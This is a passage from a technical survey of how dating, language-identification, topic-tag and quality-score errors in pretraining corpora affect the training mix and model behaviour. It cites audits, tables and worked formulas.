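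Collections of pre-modern Chinese texts are harder to date because they usually have no publication years. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on books composed before 1840 and at first used a common shortcut, dating each book by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. This placed the *Collected Works of Liang Qichao*, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because the program matched the surname Liang to the Liang dynasty. It also matched the character Yuan in another personal name to the Yuan dynasty.

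These errors excluded texts that belonged in the corpus and admitted texts written after the intended cutoff. Only about 1.5% of the corpus came from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, so most of the two centuries before the cutoff was missing. Yet the name of the Guangxu reign, which began in 1875, appeared 2,633 times. Of 11,980 training files, 327 contained at least one marker of later text, and 22 had so many that they were probably entirely late works.

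The fault showed in the resulting model's outputs. Liu gave the model the names of the Qing reigns in order, ending with the one current in 1840. The model ranked the first character of Xianfeng, the reign that began in 1851, as the most likely next character. It also explained an old word for a train as "what is now called a train".

Liu then rebuilt the corpus, using another language model to classify 9,643 books from their titles, catalogue categories, lengths and opening characters. Additional rules removed books and paragraphs that mentioned later reigns, modern scholars or publishers. The program also kept 5,291 texts from Buddhist and Daoist collections without re-dating them individually. A new model, Lüshi-1840, ranked the first character of "Xianfeng" only 203rd.

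To test the cutoff more broadly, Liu used a history of the Qing compiled between 1914 and 1927, which covers events year by year from before the cutoff to long after it. The raw surprisal of a passage depends partly on how difficult its prose is. Liu therefore divided it by the surprisal of a modern reference model on the same passage, and compared this ratio for later and earlier events:

score = (model ÷ reference, events after 1840) / (model ÷ reference, events up to 1820).

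A score of 1 means later events are no harder for the model than earlier ones, relative to the reference. Four modern models scored between 0.99 and 1.01. Lüshi-1840 scored 1.38 and the earlier model scored 1.09.

The two models differ in more than their date errors, so Liu warns against comparing them directly to conclude that the leaked text made later events less surprising to the earlier model. For example, a quarter of the earlier model's training tokens were computer-generated arithmetic exercises. The earlier model was also weak on the Qing period from the start, with surprisal on events up to 1820 already 27% above the reference, compared with 4% below for Lüshi-1840.

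A controlled series of smaller models gives better evidence. Liu trained three with the same design and number of steps, but different text.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Books labelled as older than the Qing | 1.09 |
| The corpus selected for an 1840 cutoff | 1.33 |
| The same corpus plus later court records and books | 1.16 |

The added text made up only 2.7% of the 1840 corpus, yet it lowered the score from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models had nearly the same surprisal for every decade up to the 1810s and began to differ in the 1820s, when the added court records start. A second training run of the 1840 model again scored 1.33, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the drop. Liu added the text deliberately, but a batch of misdated records would have the same effect.

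The model without Qing books scored 1.09, the same as the earlier full-size model. Missing Qing text is therefore enough to produce such a score, so the earlier model's 1.09 can't be used to measure its leak.

The experiment used text that was especially likely to affect the result, because the test history draws on the same kind of court records. A smaller or less relevant leak could go unnoticed. Liu searched the rebuilt corpus for markers that the cleaning rules had not used and found at least four books that may be too late, prefaces from 1914 and 1921, and 2,741 notes by a modern editor in one medical classic. The four books make up 0.05% of the corpus. None of Liu's tests of the model revealed this contamination, and only the list of reign names revealed even the much larger leak in the earlier model.

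The score also doesn't establish the exact cutoff, because a corpus can respect its cutoff and still contain very little about the years just before it. Lüshi-1840's surprisal starts to climb well before 1840, largely because the court chronicles in its corpus stop at 1820. Officials compiled the next set in 1856, so the corpus correctly excludes it.

### Web text and effective cutoffs

Misread serial dates let later text into a historical corpus. Web corpora tend to have the opposite problem, because crawl dates make old text look new.

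Many developers get their pages from Common Crawl, a free archive that publishes regular snapshots of the web, and use the snapshot dates to describe the age of their data. *Olmo 3* reports using 104 snapshots that roughly cover mid-2013 to late 2024. *TiC-LM* (2025) sorts 2.9 trillion tokens into 114 groups by snapshot month. Its developers left out a popular quality filter because the filter's classifier had been trained on pages from every month, so later pages would have influenced which earlier pages stayed in the corpus.

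In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model's stated cutoff differs from what they call its effective cutoff. The effective cutoff is the date of the version of a source that best matches the model, and it can vary between sources. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on each month's versions, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, and took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

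Models trained on the Pile, an open corpus with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, best fitted Wikipedia articles as they stood that month. RedPajama, a later open model, best fitted the articles as they stood in mid-2019, although its developers had included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. The researchers searched RedPajama's corpus and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it were versions from before 2023.

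Cheng and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. New Common Crawl snapshots contain many old pages, and a 2023 snapshot can hold versions of articles from as far back as 2016. Deduplication programs also miss copies with trivial differences, such as extra spaces or different citation numbers. The developers of the Falcon web corpus excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies of its articles remained on other sites.

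Two versions of Pythia, a family of language models, support this explanation. One was trained on the Pile, which repeats its Wikipedia copy three times by design. The other was trained on a deduplicated corpus without those repeats, and its effective cutoff was earlier and less distinct. The date of the newest copy therefore matters less than how often each version of the text appears.

A model like RedPajama was trained on some newer text, but on more of the older versions. If a tax rule changed in 2022, the model would probably state the old rule more often than the new one, even though its stated cutoff is later than the change. This prediction is an inference, because Cheng and colleagues measured how well the model fitted the text and didn't test its answers.

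van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, applied the same method to five newer models and found gaps of three to five years. They also tried a different test. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and checked whether it favoured a past verb ("was") or a present or future one ("is", "will"). The first year in which the past lost was their estimate of the model's current year.

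| Model | Cutoff of training data | Best-matching Wikipedia version | Current year from verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

Across 13 models, the verb test missed the training data cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method. Van Adrichem and colleagues reasonably regard the verb test as the better estimate of when the data ends, but the Wikipedia result isn't necessarily a mistake. A model may have seen enough recent text to use the right tense for 2023 and still fit the 2018 version of Wikipedia best. The older date may be a more useful warning for someone who wants up-to-date facts.

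Stated cutoffs can also be too early, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past them. This matters when researchers test a model on events it supposedly can't know about. Using only events from after the model's release is safer, though a company can still reveal newer facts to the model if it later changes the model's instructions.

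Other developers train a separate model for each year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) argues that no later text can reach the models in one such family, ChronoGPT, because every document has a publication date and the developers discard everything dated after the cutoff. This holds only if the dates are right and nobody has changed the documents since publication.

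Web pages often contain information newer than their dates. For each of 393 forecasting questions, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google for pages from before the question opened. A language model judged that 33% of the 38,879 pages they fetched contained information from after that date. Some sites had updated old articles, while others showed recent headlines beside them. One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

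These were live pages from searches about developing events, so the 33% isn't an estimate for a pretraining corpus. A snapshot stored before the cutoff can't contain later updates. But a developer who selects pages from a recent snapshot by their printed dates would face the same problem.

Leaks aren't easy to measure even with a reliable yearly model. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. A ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, where random guessing would score 0.50. If its training dates are right, its training data couldn't have contained the answers, so general associations with dates and periods must have raised its score. A test that treated every score above 0.50 as memory would have reported a leak.

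Researchers can search an open training corpus directly. Arunkumar and colleagues searched OLMo 2's corpus for exact passages from the Federal Reserve's policy statements and minutes. The latest match was from 2 November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff.

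## What happens when text is labelled with the wrong language?

Developers usually sort web pages by language early on, because many later filters differ by language. Websites don't reliably declare their language, so the label nearly always comes from a program called a language identifier. These programs work well for English and other large languages, but for some small languages, researchers have found published corpora without a single usable sentence.

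### From characters to a label

Language identification programs that are fast enough for billions of pages mostly rely on short character sequences. For example, "ing" points towards English and "sch" towards German. The program learns from labelled examples how strongly each sequence points to each language. It then combines the evidence in a new text to score each language it was trained on. The highest-scoring language becomes the label, and the developer discards text whose score falls below a threshold.

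Many developers have used one threshold for every language. According to Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, mC4, a Google corpus in 101 languages, required a score of 0.7, and another corpus called CC-100 required 0.5. Their own corpus covers more than 1,000 languages and sets a separate threshold for each, based on the scores of the pages given that label:

threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation)).

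With a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold would be 0.85. For Slovak it came out at 0.667.

Some developers label the language of whole documents, and others label each line. A document label can miss a second language on the page, while a single line may be too short to classify. For *GlotCC*, Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) labelled both documents and lines, then removed documents in which at least 60% of the lines had a different label from the document.

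A language identifier can assign only the languages in its training data, so it labels a page in any other language as a similar-looking one. Some identifiers also save memory by storing character sequences in a limited number of slots. A sequence that never appeared in training can share a slot with one that did, and the identifier may then assign a wrong language with high confidence. Kargaran and colleagues reduced this problem in GlotLID, their identifier with over 2,000 labels, by adding 157 "undetermined" labels for scripts that had no real text in the training data. They trained these labels on random strings of characters from each script.

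Tests on clean text overstate how well language identifiers work on web text. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 373,230 lines of web text in 109 language varieties, labelled by volunteers. They scored identifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. On the languages it covers, GlotLID scored 96.5 for professionally translated sentences but 68.6 for the web lines. CLD2 scored highest of the eight identifiers on the web lines, at 79.3, but it covers fewer of the languages. Even these scores may be too high for the open web, because the researchers used existing identifiers to find text for the volunteers, so pages that no identifier recognises were unlikely to be in the test.

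### How a large language swamps a small one

The base-rate effect is severe here because the web has far more text in some languages than in others. Suppose a crawl contains one billion English pages and 10,000 in a rare language. A language identifier finds 90% of the rare pages and mistakes only one English page in 10,000 for the rare language. The resulting corpus has 9,000 genuine pages and 100,000 English ones, so the identifier's precision is about 8%. On a test set with 10,000 pages in each language, the same identifier would make one such mistake, for a precision of 99.99%.

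Penedo and colleagues found mislabelled text especially in the corpora of small languages with a large close relative. Text from the larger language sometimes made up more than 90% of the smaller one's corpus. They listed words that are common in each language but rare in others, then counted the documents containing none of them. In about a third of roughly 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of the listed words. The team removed those documents unless the web address indicated the right language. In a manual check of three languages, this filtering improved precision by almost 30% in some cases.

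The text that remains often comes from a narrow range of sources. In 70% of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Small languages have little else online, but the identifier probably adds to the imbalance. For many languages it was trained mainly on religious text, so it may recognise the language of a Bible chapter more easily than that of a forum post. That error would be systematic, and checking only the accepted pages wouldn't reveal it.

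### The 2021 audit

The best-known evidence on wrong language labels comes from *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), which checked about 100 lines from each of 205 language-specific corpora in five public datasets. Fifty-one volunteers from the language-technology community, who together knew about 70 languages, marked each line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. For translation data, they could also mark a wrong translation. Volunteers who didn't know a language used dictionaries and web searches. In one dataset, they agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was correct.

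In 87 of the 205 corpora, less than half of the sampled text was correct, and in 15 none of it was. These figures need some care when used as evidence about pretraining, because 67 of the 87 corpora came from translation datasets, where a wrong translation also counted as an error. The other two datasets, OSCAR and mC4, contain ordinary text rather than translation pairs.

| | OSCAR | mC4 |
|---|---|---|
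| Languages checked | 51 | 48 |
| Wrong language, each language counted equally | 6.3% | 16.0% |
| Wrong language, weighted by size | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Not language, each language counted equally | 6.5% | 11.4% |
| Not language, weighted by size | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| Languages with less than half correct | 11 | 9 |
| Languages with nothing correct | 7 | 0 |

The weighted figures are much lower because both datasets are mostly English and other large languages, whose text was nearly all correct. A developer who sampled mC4 at random would mostly see good text and could easily miss the problem. The audit deliberately included the smallest languages, so the equally weighted figures are probably worse than they would be for a random selection of languages.

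Many errors involved languages that the identifier didn't support. Much of the text labelled Shona in mC4, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, was Kinyarwanda, from Rwanda and Uganda. Much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language spoken mainly in Ghana.

Other errors came from the language codes. OSCAR labelled text in Alemannic, a group of German dialects, as "als" because the Alemannic Wikipedia uses that code, but "als" is officially the code for Tosk Albanian. In JW300, a collection of religious translations that the team examined separately, 48 of 417 codes were for sign languages, but the text under them was mostly English or Spanish, probably because the source pages had videos with sign-language interpreters.

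Running a better language identifier over the same text only partly solved the problem. When Kreutzer and colleagues tried this on the translation corpora that were less than half correct, median precision rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%, a heavy loss for a language with little text.

### Later checks

Kargaran and colleagues got much better results when they reviewed their own corpus. They picked 653 languages at random and read up to 20 pages in each. When they didn't know a language, they looked for clues such as language codes, flags and contact addresses. On average, 93% of the text was in the right language, and the median was 100%, so at least half the languages had no errors in their samples.

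The average may be too favourable, because the reviewers left out languages they couldn't identify, which are probably more likely to have wrong labels. It also isn't directly comparable with the 2021 figures, which came from individual lines and focused on the smallest languages. Still, some improvement is likely, because an identifier that covers more languages should make fewer errors like the Shona one. The review also found ten languages that GlotLID didn't cover.

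An average error rate across languages can hide a high rate in one of them. In *MC²*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) checked all 654 websites in the Uyghur part of CulturaX, a corpus that combines mC4 and OSCAR, and found that 16% of the data was in Kazakh or Arabic, which use similar scripts. The share was 33% in OSCAR's Uyghur text. The paper's introduction gives 34% for CulturaX, but its table of corpus sizes supports 16%.

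Wrong language labels also hid useful text. Kazakh speakers in China write in Arabic script, and the major open corpora had no section for Kazakh in that script. Zhang and colleagues corrected the labels in CulturaX and recovered 65 megabytes of Kazakh that had been marked as Uyghur.

Developers may also still be using old corpora with these errors. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4 in *MameLoshnLM* and found that only 42.2% of its pages came from known Yiddish sources. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which shares its alphabet with Yiddish, and at least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations. A language identifier can't be expected to catch the translations, because they are in Yiddish, even if the Yiddish is poor.

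### Why Czech passes for Slovak

Closely related languages share many words and therefore many character sequences. "To je dobrá kniha" means "that is a good book" in both Czech and Slovak, so either label is right. Longer texts usually contain a letter that only one of the two languages uses, such as the Czech "ř" or the Slovak "ľ". But people often leave out accents when they type informally, which removes these clues.

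More training text doesn't necessarily help an identifier tell languages apart. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports that, in tests of a newer identifier, 99.1% of the remaining errors involved languages with at least 18,000 training examples. Most of these errors confused two similar languages, such as Indonesian and Malay. People also disagree about labels. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues' volunteers labelled the same line differently, more than half of the disagreements were about which kind of Arabic it was.

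Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, found Czech text, among other problems, in the Slovak part of FineWeb2. They gave an AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, read-only tools for searching the 26.5 million documents labelled as Slovak. Its instructions didn't mention Czech or any other specific fault. The agent could read up to 300 documents in each of three runs. It had to express every problem it found as a database rule, so that the researchers could count the matches in the whole corpus. A native speaker then judged samples without knowing which rule had selected them. A document counted as defective if it was not in Slovak, mixed Slovak with Czech, or was junk.

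| What the rule was meant to find | Share of corpus | Defective in sample |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated pages on free hosting sites | 5.32% | 74% |
| Adult spam (three rules) | 0.20–0.39% each | 83–100% |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 81% |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 53% |
| Suspected machine-translated pages | 0.28% | 7% |
| Random documents, for comparison | | 8% |

Each rule's sample had only 12 to 21 judged documents, so the defect rates are rough. The last rule did no better than chance.

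The rule for mixed text selected documents that three other identifiers all labelled as Czech. Agreement matters because each identifier is unreliable alone. On 36 difficult Slovak sentences from a separate test set, the three were right 22%, 67% and 69% of the time. Among the test sentences with only one correct label, all three labelled 257 as Czech, and 256 of those were Czech. But all three also labelled as Czech 28.5% of the sentences that are valid in both languages, so a person still has to check the results.

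The two Czech rules don't give the total amount of Czech in the corpus, because the researchers didn't measure recall. FineWeb2's word-list filter couldn't have removed this text, since it runs only on languages where more than 10% of documents fail the word test.

Šuppa and colleagues turned the seven rules into a list of documents to drop, which covers 6.10% of the corpus and 16.31% of its words. A developer should probably leave out the rule that failed, which alone accounts for 3.22% of the words. They also found language scores slightly above 1 on 40.4% of documents, because the identifier adds a tiny constant to each score. This is harmless unless someone treats the score as an exact probability.

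An agent may not be the best way to find such errors. When the researchers simply showed the same model the 300 documents with the lowest language scores, it produced four confirmed rules for $1.03. The agent produced two or three per run for $2.21 to $2.84, although it also measured how common each problem was. But low scores would not be much help in finding the machine-generated pages, which had an average language score of 0.98.

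### Effects on trained models

The most direct test of how wrong language labels affect a model would be to train two identical models on the same corpus, one before and one after the labels are corrected. Such experiments are scarce, and most of the evidence describes only the corpus. Šuppa and colleagues didn't measure effects on models. Kargaran and colleagues didn't train any models, partly because most minority languages have no tests for evaluating them.

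Penedo and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of wrong language labels. They trained separate models of 1.46 billion parameters on text in nine languages, changing only how they selected the text. Models trained on pages chosen by the language identifier GlotLID did better in the larger languages than models trained on pages chosen by an older one, but slightly worse in the smaller languages. The best minimum score for keeping a page also varied by language. Arabic and Russian models did best with thresholds above 0.8, while the Swahili model did best near 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili. These results show that language filtering affects a model, but they don't isolate the effect of wrong labels, because messy pages in the right language also tend to get low scores.

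Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit results with the performance of a translation model trained on two of the audited datasets and similar data. Across 21 languages, translation quality correlated at 0.44 with the share of correct sentences and at 0.66 with the amount of data. It correlated at 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates the number of correct sentences. This suggests that errors matter mainly when they leave too little correct text, but the evidence is only a correlation in a small sample, and many of the errors were bad translations rather than wrong language labels.

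The results for Yiddish are also indirect. Katz and colleagues continued training Meta's Llama 3.1 on a new Yiddish corpus of 915 million words, and the resulting model beat open models of similar size. Its gain over the original Llama shows the value of adding a lot of good Yiddish, not of correcting the labels on existing text.

Mislabelled text can also teach a model something useful. Since the label normally isn't part of the training text, a Hebrew page labelled as Yiddish still teaches the model Hebrew. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that non-English text left in the training data helps explain why supposedly English-only models can handle other languages. They tested only part-of-speech tagging and used a classifier to estimate the amount of non-English text.

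Mislabelled text complicates research on whether skills transfer between languages, because a "monolingual" model may already have learned the second language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) therefore includes a check of 5,000 lines from each training corpus. English made up at most 0.1% of the lines in each of the nine main languages, but 1.54% in Swahili.

Developers who repeat text from small languages to give them more weight also repeat the mislabelled pages, but none of these studies measured how this affects a trained model.

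## What do errors in topic tags and quality scores change?

Topic and quality are more open to disagreement than a book's date or a web page's language, which readers can usually check. One reader might file a page that explains vitamin D and also sells vitamin pills under health, while another might file it under shopping, and they might disagree about whether it is educational. Websites rarely supply topic or quality labels, so corpus builders generate them, usually by copying how a large language model labels pages. Errors in these labels affect the model being trained mainly by changing the mix of its training data.

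### How one model's judgement reaches billions of pages

A large language model can grade web pages or sort them by topic, but running it on billions of pages costs too much. Corpus builders therefore run it on a sample, train a much smaller classifier to reproduce its answers, and use that classifier to label the whole corpus.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used this method to build the educational corpus FineWeb-Edu. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, adding one point for each criterion a page met. A page earns the first point for any basic information on an educational topic, the third for introducing key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching young pupils. The team aimed at school level because they didn't want Llama to favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research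 papers. None of the five criteria mentions accuracy.

The team trained the classifier on 410,000 of these pages. An existing program turns each page into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and the classifier learns to weight these numbers so that their sum is close to Llama's grade. It then rounds the sum to a whole number. The team kept only pages with a rounded score of at least 3, which cut the collection from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

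On the other 50,000 pages, the classifier's decisions to keep or drop a page had an F1 of 82% when compared with Llama's. If precision and recall were equal, Llama would have graded 18% of the kept pages below 3, and the classifier would have dropped 18% of the pages that Llama graded 3 or higher. The exact grades match less well; AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, report an average F1 of 50% across the six grades. This matters little for a simple cutoff at 3, but more for a scheme like Olmo 3's, which relies on fine distinctions among good pages.

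Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, used the same approach for topics and formats. Their tool, WebOrganizer, gives each page one of 24 topics, such as health or politics, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or product page. The large model was Llama 3.1 405B, and the classifier that copies it has 140 million parameters. By convention, a detailed description of a tourist destination counts as History rather than Travel, health insurance as Finance & Business, and farming as Industrial. A developer who looks only at the category names could easily misread correct tags.

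*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, describes the largest of these efforts. The company labelled 23.6 billion web documents in 12 categories, including subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and technical correctness. Its classifier has half a billion parameters and was trained to imitate the labels of Qwen2.5-32B, a model 64 times as large. Labelling the corpus still took 512 processors about a week.

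| Labels | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, keep or drop | Llama 3 70B | F1 of 82% |
| FineWeb-Edu, exact grade | Llama 3 70B | Average F1 of 50% |
| WebOrganizer, topic | Llama 3.1 405B, where confident | 93.5% (worst category 87.1%) |
| WebOrganizer, format | Llama 3.1 405B, where confident | 91.8% (worst category 80.5%) |
| Essential-Web, all categories | Annotators | Within 3% of Qwen2.5-32B's own agreement |

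None of these figures is an accuracy in the ordinary sense. WebOrganizer's figures exclude pages where Llama gave its chosen category a probability below 75%, which were 14% of pages for topic and 21% for format. If the classifier disagreed with Llama on all of those pages, agreement would fall to 80% for topics and 73% for formats. Actual agreement is probably well above that, but most of the errors are likely to be on these ambiguous pages. Llama's own answers also changed on 2% to 3% of the pages it had labeled with high confidence when Wettig and colleagues shuffled the order of the categories and examples in its instructions.

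Essential-Web's figure uses a variant of Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A result within 3% of the larger model's means that little was lost in the copying, but, as with the Harvard topic classifier, it doesn't measure how good the original labels were.

Comparisons with human graders are rarer and less reassuring. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had three master's students grade each of 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a large gap on a scale from 0 to 5 with a cutoff at 3. But the researchers chose pages whose classifier scores changed most when another model rewrote them, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

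The language of the instructions affects the grade a model gives a page. AlOtaibi and colleagues had a model grade 10,000 Arabic pages twice, once with FineWeb-Edu's English instructions and once with an Arabic translation. The Arabic instructions generally produced lower grades. The team kept the English version because the model followed it better.

AlOtaibi and colleagues also compared three simpler quality classifiers with human judgements of 100 Arabic pages. Fifty pages were in the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, which includes menus and notices, and the other 50 had gone through a tool that removes such material. On the first 50, one classifier agreed with the annotators 94% of the time but found none of the good pages. The published scores imply that only three were good, so rejecting every page was enough to score 94%. Another classifier found all three but also accepted 22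 bad pages. On the cleaner 50, where good pages were far more common, the same classifier agreed with the annotators 92% of the time.

### How wrong tags change the mixture

The effect of wrong tags on the training mixture is simple to calculate. Let w_i be the weight that the developer gives to tag i, as a share of the mixture, and let T_ij be the share of text tagged i that truly belongs to topic j. The share of topic j that the model receives is

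v_j = Σ_i w_i T_ij.

Suppose the developer sets medicine to 10% of the mixture. The medicine tag is 80% precise, and 0.5% of all the other text is medicine that the classifier failed to tag. The true share of medicine is then

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.005 = 0.0845,

or 8.45%. To reach a true 10%, the developer would have to set the tag to about 12%. Setting it to zero would still leave 0.5%, which hardly matters for medicine but would matter for a topic that the developer wanted to remove completely.

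The consequences depend on which pages are mistagged as well as on the amounts the formula gives. In this example, 2% of the mixture is text on other subjects tagged as medicine. If that text consists of biology lectures, the model loses very little, but if it consists of advertisements for supplements, they take up space meant for medicine. The table T also differs between corpora, because precision depends on the base rate, and it changes if the developer applies a quality filter before setting the weights.

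Reweighting topics can magnify the effect of a single tagging error. Wettig and colleagues calculated a topic mixture that should work well on two standard benchmarks. It raised Science & Technology from 4.1% of the corpus to 25.5%, about a sixfold increase, and halved Education & Jobs. By their rules, a page from a physics course belongs under Science & Technology. If the classifier tags it as Education & Jobs, the page becomes half as likely to appear in training instead of six times as likely, a twelvefold difference.

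The way they found the mixture offers some protection against tagging errors, though, which choosing the weights by hand does not. They trained 512 small models on random mixtures, fitted a statistical model that predicts benchmark performance from the proportions, and used it to search for the best proportions. Because the small models trained on the pages as tagged, the search finds the best weight for all the pages under a tag, including the mistagged ones.

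To test whether the tags are useful, Wettig and colleagues trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each. The average score on nine benchmarks was 51.6% with the original mixture, 53.7% after reweighting topics, 53.4% after reweighting formats and 54.6% after reweighting both. The tags evidently help despite their errors, but the experiment doesn't compare them with corrected tags, so the harm from the errors is still inferred from the formula. These results all concern tags used to choose training data. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) found no clear gain in training speed or benchmark scores from placing either topic tags or quality scores next to the text.

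Mathematics is a harder case because it makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. Essential AI's classifier tagged 116 million documents as mathematics. If it wrongly tagged 0.1% of the other documents as mathematics, about 23 million of those tags, or one in five, would be wrong. The company tested the tags by training a 2.3-billion-parameter model on general web text and then on 80 billion tokens from one of several sources.

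| Source of the last 80 billion tokens | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Documents tagged as good mathematics | 21.3% | 11.0% |
| Documents tagged as mathematics, ranked by FineMath's classifier | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| FineMath, a purpose-built mathematics corpus | 26.4% | 11.7% |

The tags produced most of the improvement and required far fewer resources for each new subject. The remaining gap to FineMath could come from mathematics that the tag missed, or just as easily from FineMath's extraction software, which handles formulas better. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

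A developer needs an estimate of T to use the mixture formula. People can estimate precision by checking a sample of pages under each tag, but missed pages are usually too rare for a small sample to include many of them.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang's *Confident Learning* (2021) introduced a well-known way to estimate such tables with much less manual work. The developer trains a classifier on part of the labelled data and uses it to score the rest, then repeats this with different parts held out until every page has a score. Each topic's threshold is the average probability that the classifier gives to that topic on pages already tagged with it. The thresholds are separate because classifiers are more confident about some topics than others. If a page tagged "shopping" gets a medicine probability above the medicine threshold, the method counts it as a probable medicine page with the wrong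 tag. If the method counts 800 of 1,000 pages tagged "medicine" as medicine, 150 as shopping and 50 as biology, the estimated row of the table is 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true topic. That assumption fails if, for example, the tagger misses nurses' forum posts more often than journal articles. The method also can't reveal a mistake that the labels and the classifier share. If Llama files veterinary pages under pets, a classifier trained on Llama's labels will probably do the same, and the estimated table won't show the mistake.

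### A quality score is partly a topic score

A quality filter changes the mix of topics even if the developer never looks at a topic tag. Wettig and colleagues measured this for two popular filters, FineWeb-Edu's classifier and DCLM. The DCLM filter was trained to recognise text that resembles a set of good examples, mostly conversations with GPT-4. They also calculated the best topic mixtures for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations.

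| Topic | Original corpus | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% | 26.3% | 2.3% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 12.3% |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 16.5% |

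FineWeb-Edu's filter brings the shares of science and health text closer to the best mixture for exam questions, but it moves the shares of sports and hobbies text further from the best mixture for questions about everyday situations. In the trained models, the filter raised the score on MMLU, which uses exam questions, from 30.3% to 34.3% and lowered the score on HellaSwag, which covers everyday situations, from 57.5% to 56.0%.

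Wettig and colleagues then separated the two effects. They measured how much of the filtered corpus each combination of topic and format made up, then drew random pages from the original corpus in the same proportions, ignoring the quality scores. FineWeb-Edu's filter had raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.2%, and the random pages raised it to 53.8%, which is 84% of the gain. For DCLM's filter, the random pages recovered only 35% of the gain. So most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit in this test came from training on more science and reference articles and less entertainment, while most of DCLM's came from choosing better pages within each topic.

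A developer can correct this side effect by setting the topic and format shares first, then applying the quality filter within each group. With FineWeb-Edu's scores, this raised the HellaSwag score to 62.5% and the average to 56.2%. The correction depends on the tags, so errors in the tags would carry over into it.

### What a high score rewards

Many quality filters, like DCLM's, learn from a small set of good examples rather than from grades. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found that such a filter works mainly by removing bad text. Developers have generally assumed that it works by finding web pages that resemble the examples.

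Researchers built filters from several sets of good examples, applied each filter to a large web corpus at different levels of strictness, and trained a 350-million-parameter model on each selection. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It also made the models better at predicting the good examples at first, but for almost every set this trend reversed as the filter got stricter, which is not what we would expect if the filters worked by finding text like the examples. With two of the sets, strict filtering left the model worse at predicting the examples than a model trained on unfiltered text.

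The formula for the score explains why. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good is how probable the document is among the good examples and p_web is how probable it is among ordinary web pages. Take a page with p_good = 0.004 and p_web = 0.002, in arbitrary units, and another with 0.001 and 0.0001. The first page is four times as typical of the good examples but scores only 0.67. The second scores 0.91 because it is so unlike the ordinary web.

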